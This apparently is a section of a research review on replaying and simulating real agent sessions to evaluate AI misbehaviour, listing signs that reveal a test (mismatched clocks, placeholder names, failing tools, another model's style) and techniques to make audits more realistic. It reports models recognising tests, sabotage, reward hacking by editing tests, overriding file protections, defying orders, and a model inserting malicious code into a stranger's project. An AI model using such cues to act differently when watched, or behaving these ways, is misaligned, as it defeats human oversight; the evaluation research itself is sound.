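Suppose that 40% of sessions can be rebuilt, and that the agent misbehaves in 10 per 100,000 of these and in 40 per 100,000 of the rest. The true overall rate is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 28 per 100,000. An evaluator who replays only the sessions that can be rebuilt will report 10, which is too low by a factor of 2.8. Replaying more of these sessions makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the bias.

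The difference is more likely to go in this direction for agents, though it could go the other way, because the sessions hardest to rebuild are often those in which an agent can do harm outside its sandbox.

Same-model resampling won't reveal the bias if the developer compares replayed sessions only with the same sessions in production. Both rates would be 10, and the environment would appear perfect. The developer should also compare the replayed sessions with production traffic as a whole.

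For the deployed model, this takes little extra work. A grader can read a session's recorded transcript even if nobody can rebuild its environment, so the developer can measure the deployed model's rate in both groups. If those rates are 10 and 40, and the candidate has a rate of 15 in the rebuilt sessions, scaling up by 2.8 gives a forecast of 42. This assumes that the ratio between the two groups' rates is the same for the candidate as for the deployed model. A more careful version divides sessions by the services they use and weights each group by its share of real traffic. This doesn't work for a group in which no session can be rebuilt, because there is no candidate result to weight.

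OpenAI's data have several such gaps. Besides the business, API, Codex and file-attachment traffic mentioned earlier, the chat study excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may use Temporary Chats for more sensitive questions, and someone who attaches a spreadsheet probably needs more tool calls. Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against production traffic with the same exclusions, so their reported errors apply to the included ChatGPT traffic and could be larger elsewhere.

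The Codex sample has a similar gap because it left out sessions without the full state of the code. If those sessions were more likely to involve several machines or work outside a repository, the sample would under-represent some of the riskier work. An evaluator who publishes a misbehaviour rate from such a sample should also publish the share of sessions left out and, where possible, the deployed model's rate in those sessions.

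## Signs of a test that an imperfect reconstruction leaves

An error in a reconstruction can give the candidate a wrong fact, such as a software test that fails when it should pass. It can also show the candidate that its environment isn't real. A candidate that concludes it is being tested may behave differently for the rest of the session, even if the reconstruction makes no more errors.

### Suspicion from the environment and from the task

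The request itself can make a model suspect a test, even if the reconstruction has no errors. For example, a model asked to help change the values of its own successor may suspect a test because few real users ask for that. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) calls this task-driven awareness. The paper contrasts it with environment-driven awareness, which comes from the surroundings, such as tool outputs that look fake or a user who doesn't write like a real one.

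Only the first cause is a problem for most replays, because the tasks come from real use. A genuine request that makes the candidate suspicious in a replay will probably also make it suspicious after release, so the test still represents deployment. An evaluator who appends a new request to the recording, as in LURE, loses this advantage.

To isolate the environment's contribution, Souly and colleagues re-created benign tasks from real sessions. They started with the institute's own Claude Code sessions and had a language model summarise the task in each one. They then ran those tasks in a simulated environment built on Petri, with tools and a system prompt modelled on Claude Code's. This gave them three of the four possible combinations:

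| Task | Real environment | Simulated environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding | Original sessions | Re-created sessions |
| Research with an opportunity for sabotage | No data | Test scenarios |

The tasks in the first row are the same, so a model that can tell the two groups of sessions apart must be using the environment, or the writing style of the model that worked in it. The environment is the same throughout the second column, so any difference there comes from the task.

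When Souly and colleagues gave Claude models one original and one re-created session, most did worse than chance at picking out the test. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. All the models found the sabotage scenarios easier to recognise as tests, and often gave as their reason that the situation was unusually sensitive. When Sonnet 4.5 compared sabotage scenarios run in the original Petri with ones run in the improved environment, it rated those from the original as more test-like 74% of the time.

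They also counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Across the research scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview did this in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The rates for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. These figures include suspicion raised by the task itself, so they don't measure how often a faulty environment reveals a test.

A replay is harder to disguise than these re-created sessions because the rebuilt environment can contradict genuine outputs from earlier in the recording. The re-created sessions began from a summary of the task and had no such outputs.

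### Nine signs

The table gives an example of each sign from the billing session. "Documented" means a study has recorded models reacting to the sign or to something very similar, usually in an invented scenario rather than a replay. "Inferred" means the sign follows from how evaluators rebuild sessions, but no recorded case supports it.

| Sign | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks and dates that disagree | The conversation is from March, but a new file has a date in June | Documented |
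| Missing history | The user mentions last week's work, but the repository has one commit | Documented |
| Missing credentials or broken services | The issue tracker rejects the token that worked in call 4 | Documented |
| Placeholders for personal data | "[NAME_2]" has commented on issue 412 | Documented |
| Files invented to fill gaps | The tax_rates module is far tidier than the code around it | Inferred |
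| Stale pages | The documentation omits a release that the package registry offers | Inferred |
| Writes that have no effect | The branch from call 6 is missing from the list of branches | Anecdotal |
| Absent tool definitions | The prefix contains tracker searches, but the candidate has no tracker tool | Inferred |
| Another model's style | The earlier messages don't read like the candidate's own | Documented |

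### Clocks and dates

An agent can learn the time from several sources. *SCLATE* (2026), a system for running agents through weeks of simulated work, keeps three of them on the same clock: the date in the system prompt, the output of shell commands, and the timestamps in the agent's memory records. A replay has more sources, including file dates, commits, web pages and every timestamp in the prefix. If the evaluator sets the sandbox's clock back to March but runs the mock issue tracker on another machine, a comment the candidate posts there may be dated June.

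In Habdank's *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents operated the life-support system of a simulated lunar habitat, and their reports cited two simpler faults as signs that the habitat wasn't real. The sensors' timestamps counted up from zero instead of giving calendar dates, and two consecutive readings had identical timestamps. Habdank fixed the second fault by moving the clock forward slightly at each tool call.

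Advancing the clock with each tool call can also reveal that an environment is simulated. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) used such a clock in a simulated Slack workspace where agents assigned staff to a project. They examined the reasoning of 350 agents, five in each of 70 runs. Of these, 38 (11%) noticed that the environment was simulated but didn't treat the people or the situation as made up. About 85% of the relevant sentences in their reasoning were about the clock. One agent calculated that each check for new messages took about five seconds, so a four-minute wait would take about 48 checks. Another 90 agents (26%) treated the situation, the people or the data as made up.

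The clock finding depends heavily on the model. Two GLM models accounted for 30 of the 38 cases, and the two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90 agents with broader suspicions. An evaluator who tests a reconstruction with only one model could therefore miss a sign that another model would mention in a third of its sessions.

A replay that runs faster than real time needs some rule for moving the clock, so it can easily have the same fault. If the rule adds five seconds for every call, listing a folder will appear to take as long as running the whole test suite. The timestamps in the prefix would show that this wasn't true earlier in the session.

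Even a perfectly restored clock may look wrong to the candidate, which is usually newer than the session. Suppose the session took place in March and the candidate's training data run to May. If the candidate has learned of a version of the date library released in April, it has evidence that the date in its system prompt is false. The system prompt may also name the earlier model. Both signs are inferred, but they can arise even when the reconstruction contains no mistakes.

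### Missing history, credentials and tools

A new environment often looks unused. In Habdank's habitat, the equipment readings were zero at the start because the plant had never run, and one agent reported that the simulation "has not ticked". Similarly, a rebuilt coding sandbox can have an empty command history, no cached files and an uptime of two minutes, even though the conversation describes hours of work.

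Credentials and connections fail more visibly. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduces an earlier security incident, quotes GLM 5.2's reasoning when the model couldn't fetch a file through a proxy. The model reasoned that a working sandbox would have returned the file, and concluded that the task was a benchmark of whether an agent would use the proxy correctly, give up or invent the data.

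A broken proxy is weak evidence of a test by itself, since proxies break in real sessions too. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often such failures happen in tests. If a tool that worked earlier stops working in 2% of real sessions and 20% of replays, one failure multiplies the odds that the session is a test by ten. That is 2.3 nats, as much evidence as 115 outputs that each add 0.02 nats. An evaluator should therefore fix conspicuous failures before working on small differences in wording.

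Tool definitions can also be missing. In EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues replay recorded agent sessions without live tools because the users' machines aren't available. The earlier tool calls remain in the conversation, but the model receives no definitions of those tools through the programming interface. Li and colleagues don't measure whether models notice this mismatch, and it may not matter much when a model is only asked to rate a transcript. In a safety replay, the candidate model would discover that the tools were missing as soon as it tried to use them.

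A less obvious mismatch occurs when the harness has changed since the session. If the developer has renamed a tool or added a required argument, the tool definitions won't match the calls in the prefix. The candidate may copy an old call and get an error that the original agent never got.

### Placeholders and invented content

Developers remove personal data from real sessions before using them. If they replace each name with a label, the agent being tested will read a conversation between people called "[NAME_1]" and "[NAME_2]". Agents in Habdank's study noticed placeholder names for the crew and treated them as evidence of a test. Realistic substitutes can also suggest a test if developers change a colleague's name in the conversation but not in the Git history, because the same person then appears under two names.

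Invented files may all share one style and date from the same minute because a single model wrote them, whereas the files in a real project build up over years and come from several people. Invented files also tend to be too relevant to the task. A language model that fills a workspace for a debugging task is unlikely to add an abandoned experiment or somebody's holiday photos.

The evaluator's own files can also reveal the test. One of Habdank's agents read files outside its workspace, found the injected attack labelled as test material, and refused to follow it. A rebuilt session contains similar material, including the original trajectory and the list of which text the reconstruction agents inferred. If the candidate can open either one, accuracy elsewhere does little to hide the test. The candidate may also recognize the stand-in software from training. Another agent in the study identified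 the habitat simulator, an open-source program called BioSim, from its sensor names and reporting style.

Old pages reveal a test mainly when they appear beside newer content. A documentation page from March matches what a user would have seen in March, but a live package registry offers a version that the page doesn't mention. The candidate may also be able to tell that the page is outdated if its training data included a later edition.

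Writes that have no effect are probably harder for the candidate to explain away. Real services have delays, but a file that the candidate has just saved should not return to its old contents. The only direct evidence is the online comment mentioned earlier, that models tend to bring up evaluations when a file changes unexpectedly. Habdank lists related faults among the signs in the habitat, such as crew members who briefly disappeared from their compartments and displays that did not match the controls.

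### Made-up tool outputs

A tool simulator can produce any of these faults, and a capable candidate may start to check for them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which another model wrote the tool outputs. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the outputs were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in less than 10%.

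Some models looked for technical proof that a site was real. Mythos 5 once decided that it had reached the real GitHub because the site's security certificate carried a recognised authority's signature. In another run, it concluded that the site's data, including the certificate, was being made up on the fly. Opus 5 considered testing whether the certificates were mathematically valid, and realised that the "ok" from an earlier check could also be made up.

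Opus 5 was right, since the simulator also wrote the results of such checks. When a replay combines a simulator with a real container, the container makes most outputs more accurate, but it also lets the candidate run real calculations on simulated data. If the simulator invents a commit identifier, which Git computes from the commit's contents, the candidate can recompute it and find that it doesn't match. No study has reported a candidate running this check in a replay, but the certificate examples suggest that current models would come up with it.

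Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed a real session from July 2026, in which Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's software project during a test with internet access. The researchers replaced the session's history with a summary, changed some details, and let several models continue with simulated tools. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour. Cybersecurity challenges often contain simulated services, so models have more reason to suspect a simulation there than in ordinary coding. Even so, the increase in recognition from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra suggests that a reconstruction good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next.

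### Earlier turns by another model

A candidate normally continues a session that another model began. Li and colleagues measured how much the identity of that other model affects whether a session looks like a test. They had each of six models rate real sessions from all six, with about 50 sessions for every pairing of rater and writer. None of the sessions was a test, so ideally the ratings wouldn't depend on which model wrote the session.

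Differences between the models that wrote the sessions accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the ratings (their total squared deviation from the average), and differences between the models that rated them accounted for 27.08%. Every rater rated the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like.

Deployment simulation replaces the last response with the candidate's own, which might weaken this effect. To test this, Li and colleagues removed up to nine messages from the end of each conversation, had the rating model write replacements, and asked it to rate the result.

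| Messages regenerated | Variance explained by the original model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25% |
| 1 | 11.31% |
| 3 | 10.18% |
| 5 | 8.39% |
| 9 | 9.86% |

The effect hardly changed, so a session that starts with another model's prefix keeps much of the impression the prefix gives, even after the candidate adds several turns of its own. After release, the earlier turns would usually be the candidate's own, so the same session could look more or less like a test than it did in the replay, depending on which model wrote the replayed prefix. In these data, a prefix by Opus 4.5 would make a session look more genuine than one by a GPT or Gemini model.

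Part of the effect comes from the users, because people who choose different agents may bring different tasks. Li and colleagues reduced each session to the user's first message and one response. The original model explained 2.8% of the variance when its own response was kept, and 1.0% when the rating model wrote the response. In this smaller experiment, roughly a third of the effect therefore came from the tasks, which are the same in a replay as in real use, and the rest came from the model's style.

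Style matters less if the two models write alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more test-like, the shortened sessions averaged 0.70 for GPT-5.3, 0.72 for GPT-5.4 and 0.57 for Opus 4.5. A developer who replays sessions from a previous model in the same family would probably see a smaller shift than an outside evaluator who uses another company's sessions. Even if the shift is small, the candidate may still be able to tell whose turns they are, since models in the prefill experiments described earlier often denied that another model's work was their own when asked.

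The same effect complicates the 62% result for the Opus 4.5 preview. The original sessions in that comparison all came from Sonnet 4.5, but the re-created sessions each model judged were its own work. The preview may have recognised a difference in style as well as a flaw in the environment.

### OpenAI's comparison on chat traffic

Williams and colleagues compared real traffic, replayed conversations and traditional tests, all with GPT-5.2, on three measures. The first is detection, the classification test described earlier, with a separate copy of GPT-5.2 as the detector. The second is verbalised awareness, a statement in the model's reasoning that it is in an alignment evaluation. The third is metagaming, which is reasoning about the oversight process, such as what a grader would reward, instead of about the task. Metagaming can occur without any statement that the model is in a test.

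| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test | 5.38% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 98.9–100% |
| Verbalised awareness | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 0.84–76.0% |

Replay did far better than the traditional tests. Even with a factor of 2.6, its verbalised-awareness rate would be at most about 0.05%, roughly 25 times lower than in the best group of alignment tests.

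The detection result is weaker evidence about the environment than it looks. The detector's reasoning relied mostly on obvious features of the request, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms on real traffic were conversations in which users informally tested the model or asked for help with schoolwork. A replayed conversation contains the same request as the original, so a detector that relies on the request will label both the same way, even if the rest of the environment is poorly rebuilt.

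Several signs from the table also had little chance to appear. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, so the earlier turns were in its own style. Each replay added only one response, and the data excluded conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues removed personal details before using any conversations, so both groups given to the detector probably had the same gaps.

The forecasting study, which used its own grader, does cover a change of model. GPT-5.2 verbalised awareness in 10.3 of every 100,000 production responses. The replay, in which GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, predicted a rate of 2.7 for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 2.2. Inheriting another model's turns therefore didn't noticeably raise suspicion in chat. However, the forecast corresponds to only about five cases, and the two models are closely related.

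### Longer sessions with tools

These chat results don't settle the question for agents, because every tool output is another opportunity for a mistake. If the candidate has an independent 1% chance of noticing a sign of the test in each output, it has a 37% chance of noticing at least one in a session of 46 calls and an 87% chance in a session of 200.

Williams and colleagues also applied the detector to their simulated Codex sessions, but they emphasise the realism win rate. Even if a judge does no better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones, GPT-5.5, the candidate, may still have become suspicious while it was working, when it could run a command to check something that looked odd.

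An agent's reasoning can contain signs that it suspects a test even when its reports rarely do. After Habdank had corrected the habitat's faults, only three of 672 episodes had a report that used a word such as "simulation". But in the reasoning recorded before any attack began, Grok 4.7 used such a word in 75% of episodes and Grok 4.6 in 8%. Nearly all of the Grok 4.7 cases occurred during the first shift, when the agent was looking over the plant. The word count is crude, since an agent might use "simulate" in its ordinary technical sense, but the reports alone would have suggested that the problem was solved. Evaluators can't make this check for models that return no reasoning.

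GPT-6 Astra used such words in only 3% of the habitat episodes, but it called its tool outputs fabricated in 89% of the cybersecurity runs. The habitat is a working program that computes its readings, while a language model invented the outputs in the cybersecurity runs. That may explain much of the gap, but the tasks and the counting methods also differed.

### Suspicion during real use

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't eliminate suspicion, because models sometimes mistake real environments for tests. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the real people it was targeting as simulated "personas". When Järviniemi and colleagues later questioned it, one reason it gave was that the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many real developers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, because every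 invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that let the model continue its task.

An evaluator should compare the suspicion rate in replays with the rate in real sessions, using the same monitor for both. The monitor also has to separate suspicion from accurate description. In the Slack study, a judge model picked out 3,768 sentences that seemed to show awareness, but a second check found that only 38% treated the world as constructed. Many of the others were true of any deployed agent, such as a remark that it wakes up when a message arrives. Taraz and colleagues removed those sentences before counting suspicious agents, which lowered the count from 140 to 128.

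## Making replayed and simulated sessions harder to recognise

Many of the fixes for these signs come from automated audits. In a Petri audit, an auditor model invents the environment. It doesn't have to match a recorded session, but it also has no real files, services or conversation to work from.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two of these remedies. A second model checks each of the auditor's actions and returns any that look implausible to be revised, and researchers rewrote the scenarios to add detail and make temptations less obvious. On Claude models, the two changes together cut evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. The checks alone cut it by 37.2% and the new scenarios alone by 21.7%.

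An evaluator could apply the same filter to a tool simulator's outputs. Rewriting scenarios is less relevant, because the main problem in replay is what Souly and colleagues call environment-driven awareness.

### Real prompts, tools and code for the auditor

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave a Petri auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. In their five main scenarios, a user asks the model to make a failing software test pass without changing any tests, but no change to the code can do this. The researchers wanted to see whether the model would cheat by editing the test, a form of reward hacking.

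Across 50 audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the library raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. A version without the codebases also raised the rate substantially, so the real code doesn't explain the whole gain. Kissane and colleagues didn't test system prompts and tool definitions separately.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of real code on its own by giving auditors one open-source project. Judge models rated realism from 1 to 10 for ten combinations of behaviour, auditor and tested model. The average rating rose by more than a point in two combinations, from 6.3 to 7.5 and from 6.8 to 8.3. In the other eight, where the average was already above 7, it changed by at most 0.6.

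The reasons given by Kissane and colleagues' judge suggest how real material helps. With the library, the judge was much less likely to call a transcript "too clean". It cited inconsistent tool outputs slightly more often, probably because the auditor had more detail to keep track of. Running a replay in a container avoids much of that problem.

Real material helped less when the task looked like a test. In one scenario, a model learned that a newer version was about to replace it and had a chance to block its shutdown. Adding the library alone left the win rate near zero against a mixed set of real conversations. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it to 19.3%. The library consistently improved realism on three ordinary coding tasks.

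Kissane and colleagues also gave the auditor real user messages to imitate in chat audits, but this helped little. A replay doesn't need to imitate the user as long as it stops before the user's next message.

### Running the model in its real harness

An auditor that copies a system prompt can still get details of the harness wrong. DISH, one of two techniques that Ahlqvist and colleagues tested, runs the model inside the actual Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI program. It intercepts the requests between the program and the model, so the auditor can control the content while the program supplies its own system prompt, tool definitions and reminders.

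Meridian Labs' *Dish*, the documentation for the released software, explains how an evaluator can build a repository of real code into the container. File reads and shell commands then return real content instead of content the auditor made up. A replay can use the repository from the original session.

Starting in the middle of a session is harder. Lim and Neo used an imitation of Claude Code's system prompt in their continuation audits because it was difficult to load an existing session into the real program. Intercepting the program's requests may get around this, since the evaluator can insert the recorded prefix before each request reaches the model. But the program also keeps its own record of the session, and if that record doesn't match the prefix, the program's reminders could contradict the prefix.

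Ahlqvist and colleagues removed the harness text from the transcripts that the judges read, to check whether it alone explained the higher win rates. DISH still beat ordinary Petri for most models, but the advantage disappeared for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the judge had apparently responded only to the harness text in that case.

### Letting the tested model criticise the simulation

Critique refinement, the other technique, improves each of the auditor's actions before the tested model receives it:

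1. The auditor drafts an action, such as a user message or a tool output.
2. A separate instance of the tested model criticises the draft and suggests how to make the transcript look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another instance of the tested model compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more genuine.

In the main version, the auditor writes four drafts, takes each through two rounds of steps 2 to 4, and enters the four results in a knockout contest. The table shows the realism win rate before and after each technique. The scenarios differ between the columns, so the techniques aren't directly comparable.

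| Tested model | Critique refinement, 149 varied scenarios | Real harness, 24 coding scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not in this comparison | 1% → 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

In the harness column, only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. Combining a real harness with four rounds of refinement gave every model its highest win rate in the coding scenarios, but GPT-5.5 still reached only 9%. Refinement, but not the harness, reduced how often models said they were in a test. For Opus 4.7 in the real harness, refinement lowered the average awareness score from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

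Refinement is expensive because each action takes 31 model calls instead of one: four drafts, eight critiques, eight revisions, eight comparisons and three knockout matches. Ahlqvist and colleagues estimated that a refined audit of 30 turns cost roughly as much as an ordinary audit of 235 turns. When they spent the money on longer audits instead, the auditor found more concerning behaviour, but the conversations were less realistic.

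Adding rounds of criticism helped much more than adding drafts. Sixteen rounds on a single draft raised the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 34%, while extra drafts without criticism barely changed it. But the extra rounds also made the auditor stray further from the test it was supposed to run. Its adherence to the instructions, which judge models scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

The main version of refinement reduced adherence modestly for most models, but GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.88 to 0.73. GPT-5.5's critiques caused the drop. Only 9% of them mentioned the test's specific purpose, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's, and adherence recovered when Opus 4.8 took over as critic. The realism gains remained when Ahlqvist and colleagues counted only scenarios in which the auditor followed its instructions.

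### Using critique refinement in a replay

A replay has to preserve the facts of the recorded session as well as its purpose. Suppose the candidate in the billing session tries to close issue 412, and the real tracker would reject the request because the user lacks permission. A critic that scores only realism might still rate a success message higher. The evaluator should therefore refine only the parts of a simulated output that the log, the container and the mock services don't determine, and should not change real outputs.

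This also reduces the number of model calls. Refining every output in a session of 46 tool calls would take about 1,400 model calls. If 36 of those outputs can come from the container and the log, refining the other ten takes 310. To reduce the number further, Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest refining only a few crucial turns and stopping once a draft is realistic enough.

If a developer compares two candidate models and each critiques its own environment, the models may receive different outputs for the same tool call. The developer then can't tell whether a difference in behaviour comes from the model or the environment. Using the same critic for both avoids this, but the environment may then contain signs of simulation that only one of the candidates would detect.

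The method also gives the tested model some influence over its own test. The model could, in principle, recommend a subtle marker to help it recognise the test later. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they didn't investigate it.

### Why one study neared parity and another stayed below 20%

The scenarios in the table often involve sabotage or escape, which may look suspicious in any environment. The re-creations of 50 real Claude Code sessions described earlier avoid that problem. Refinement raised their win rate by 11 to 26 percentage points across four models, and using the real harness raised it by 6 to 16 points for three of them. But even with the better of the two methods, the win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and combining the methods gave no consistent further gain.

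Williams and colleagues, by contrast, reached a win rate of 49.5% with OpenAI's tool simulator. The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the win rate, so their results don't contradict each other.

| | OpenAI's simulated coding sessions | Re-created Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|
| State supplied | Shared prefix, original trajectory, code, past tool calls, read-only network access | First user message |
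| Part that can reveal the test | The agent's last turn | Everything after the first user message, and any invented system prompt or tools |
| Tested model | GPT-5.5, continuing GPT-5.4's sessions | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 |
| Judge | GPT-5.4 | The tested model |
| Tuning | Eight rounds, alternating between simulator and judge | Refinement of each action within a session |

The supplied state probably matters most. Without its four aids, OpenAI's simulator won only 11.6% of comparisons, in the same range as the re-creations' win rates. But a more capable judge might also have noticed faults that GPT-5.4 missed. Neither study measured how the win rate changes with the number of tool calls.

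An experiment could separate these causes by varying them one at a time. The evaluator would take, say, 200 real coding sessions with saved files and at least 50 tool calls after the prefix. Half of the prefixes would end at the first user message and half at a later one. A simulator would continue each session four times, using the prefix alone, the prefix with the original trajectory, the prefix with a container, and the prefix with both. Three judges, including one never used for tuning, would compare each continuation with the real one after 5, 20 and 50 tool calls.

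This would take 800 simulated continuations and 14,400 judgments, with every pair shown in both orders. Each win rate would have a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the supplied state is the main cause, the win rate should rise as the simulator gets more of it, whichever judge reads the transcripts. If the judge matters more, different judges should give the same transcripts very different scores. Testing a second model would double the number of continuations but show whether the result depends on the model.

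Lim and Neo's continuation audits come closest to this experiment, but the continuations were short, and the auditor had neither the project's code nor the rest of the original trajectory. The public sessions Lim and Neo used come with saved repository states, so an outside researcher could add the container condition without access to a company's logs.

### How realism changes measured misbehaviour

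In some studies, more realistic tests revealed less misbehaviour, whereas they should reveal more if models behave well because they recognise a test. The clearest case is Gram, a Petri-style auditing framework for Gemini agents that Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar published in May 2026. According to a summary by Ahlqvist and colleagues, more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero.

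The artificial scenarios may have provoked the sabotage, perhaps because the model followed the nudges or treated the scenario as a game. If so, the earlier rates were too high. Alternatively, the realistic scenarios may no longer have given the model a reason or a chance to commit sabotage, in which case a rate near zero reveals little about what it would do if it had both. Gram's result doesn't show which explanation is right, because both the environments and the nudges changed.

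The measured rate is a product of two probabilities:

P(misbehaviour) = P(opportunity) × P(misbehaviour | opportunity)

Suppose an artificial test offers an opportunity to misbehave in 90% of sessions, and the model takes it in 20% of those, so it misbehaves in 18% of all sessions. In a realistic version, it misbehaves in 2% of all sessions. If the realistic version still offers an opportunity in 90% of sessions, the model now takes only about 2% of those opportunities and has behaved much better. If it offers one in only 10% of sessions, the model still takes 20% of them and is as willing to misbehave as before.

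Agents sometimes miss the opportunity to misbehave that a test is meant to give them. After changing Petri, Anthropic found that several models took drastic, unrequested action less often. Judging from the transcripts, some models seemed to have simply missed the temptations, which now came later and among more mundane material. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, a colleague's access token was supposed to be in a nearby file, but in several sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it.

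Slater and colleagues found that, with Grok 4.5 as the auditor, adding a real codebase lowered the average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one tested model and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another, on a scale from 1 to 10. These were also the two combinations of auditor and tested model in which realism had clearly risen. The tested models may have been more careful with a real project, or the codebase may have limited the auditor's choice of scenario. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the scores were close to the minimum with or without the codebase.

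Kissane and colleagues saw no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Their scenarios specify the impossible test in advance, so making them more realistic was less likely to remove the opportunity to cheat. But their yes-or-no grading may have been too coarse to detect a modest change. Slater and colleagues reran the same scenarios with other models and graded the transcripts on a 10-point scale of their own, which showed a clear drop in cheating in three of four combinations. Kissane and colleagues' grading showed no significant effect on the same transcripts.

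In Ahlqvist and colleagues' audits, refinement raised the average concerning-behaviour score for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowered it for GPT-5.5. Refinement made the audits longer, more gradual and less openly harmful in much the same way for every model analysed, so the difference came from how the models responded.

In one scenario, where the model is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market, a blunt system prompt made Sonnet 4.6 look safer than it was. When the prompt stated the assistant's role openly, every model refused to help. In the realistic version, which read like ordinary shop software, Sonnet 4.6 searched for the drug and returned a ranked list of sellers before stopping, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refused.

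Another scenario put the model in charge of environmental monitoring at a power station. In the original audit, GPT-5.5 learned that managers were about to submit falsified emissions data, and it alerted the regulator against orders. The realistic version contained no imminent false report and no order to stand down, and GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the authorised channel. It may have behaved better because the scenario was more believable, or only because there was no crisis. GPT-5.5's average fell by almost the same amount in audits that followed their instructions closely. Failure to run the intended test therefore doesn't explain most of the drop, but running a milder version of it might.

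Part of the increase for the other models could come from the scoring rules. Petri's judge gives at most 4 out of 10 for anything a model does after saying it believes the situation isn't real. Refinement made such statements rarer, so fewer actions fell under this limit, and the average could have risen even if the models' actions had not changed.

A developer who replays ordinary traffic wants to measure, among other things, how rarely the agent has an opportunity to misbehave, so an evaluator shouldn't add any opportunities. The simulator mustn't remove them either, for example by answering every unusual request with an error. If the evaluator appends a request or plants a temptation, the report should state how many sessions contained a real opportunity and how many contained misbehaviour.

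A realism score can't replace that count. Lim and Neo's three scenarios had almost the same realism win rates, but the behaviour each was designed to reveal occurred in 1% to 6% of sessions in one scenario and 87% to 94% in another, where the agent overrode a file's read-only protection. When Lim and Neo added a project instruction not to edit such files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never overrode the protection, and Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. Records of real sessions often lack the project's instruction file, so a replay without it could look realistic and still greatly overestimate misbehaviour.

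### Tuning a test against one judge

As with OpenAI's simulator, tuning may remove only the signs that one judge detects. This risk is especially clear in critique refinement, where instances of the tested model criticise the actions, choose between them and then judge the transcript. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 judge the coding transcripts for Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge those for GPT-5.5. The combination of harness and refinement still came first both times, so the gains didn't depend entirely on one model's preferences.

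Choosing the best of several sessions inflates the score, even without any tuning. In the longer audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, the auditor could go back and try again, which produced several versions of each conversation. The researchers picked the version with the highest realism win rate, then measured its win rate again on comparisons they hadn't used to pick it.

| Tested model | Single ordinary audit | Best version, same comparisons | Best version, new comparisons |
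|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9% | 25.8% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 4.6% | 1.6% |

About half of the apparent gain was real for Sonnet 4.6, and none of it was for Opus 4.8. An evaluator who tries ten simulator prompts and reports the best score makes the same mistake, and should instead retest the chosen prompt on real sessions that were not used to choose it.

A judge can also identify audits by a feature unrelated to realism. Kissane and colleagues asked a judge to find one audit among many real conversations. It sometimes picked the audit because it was longer than the others, although real conversations can be long too. Tuning against that judge would have made the audits shorter but not more realistic.

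A model's statements about being tested are an equally unreliable target. Kissane and colleagues had an auditor go back and rewrite its message whenever the tested model voiced suspicion. This lowered the rate of such statements, but the researchers abandoned the approach. It can't distinguish a model that isn't suspicious from one that has stopped voicing its suspicions.

The safest way to tune a replay is to use one judge for the tuning, confirm the result with a judge from another model family, and then repeat same-model resampling. If a change raises the realism win rate but moves the deployed model's rates in the replay away from its production rates, the evaluator should undo it.
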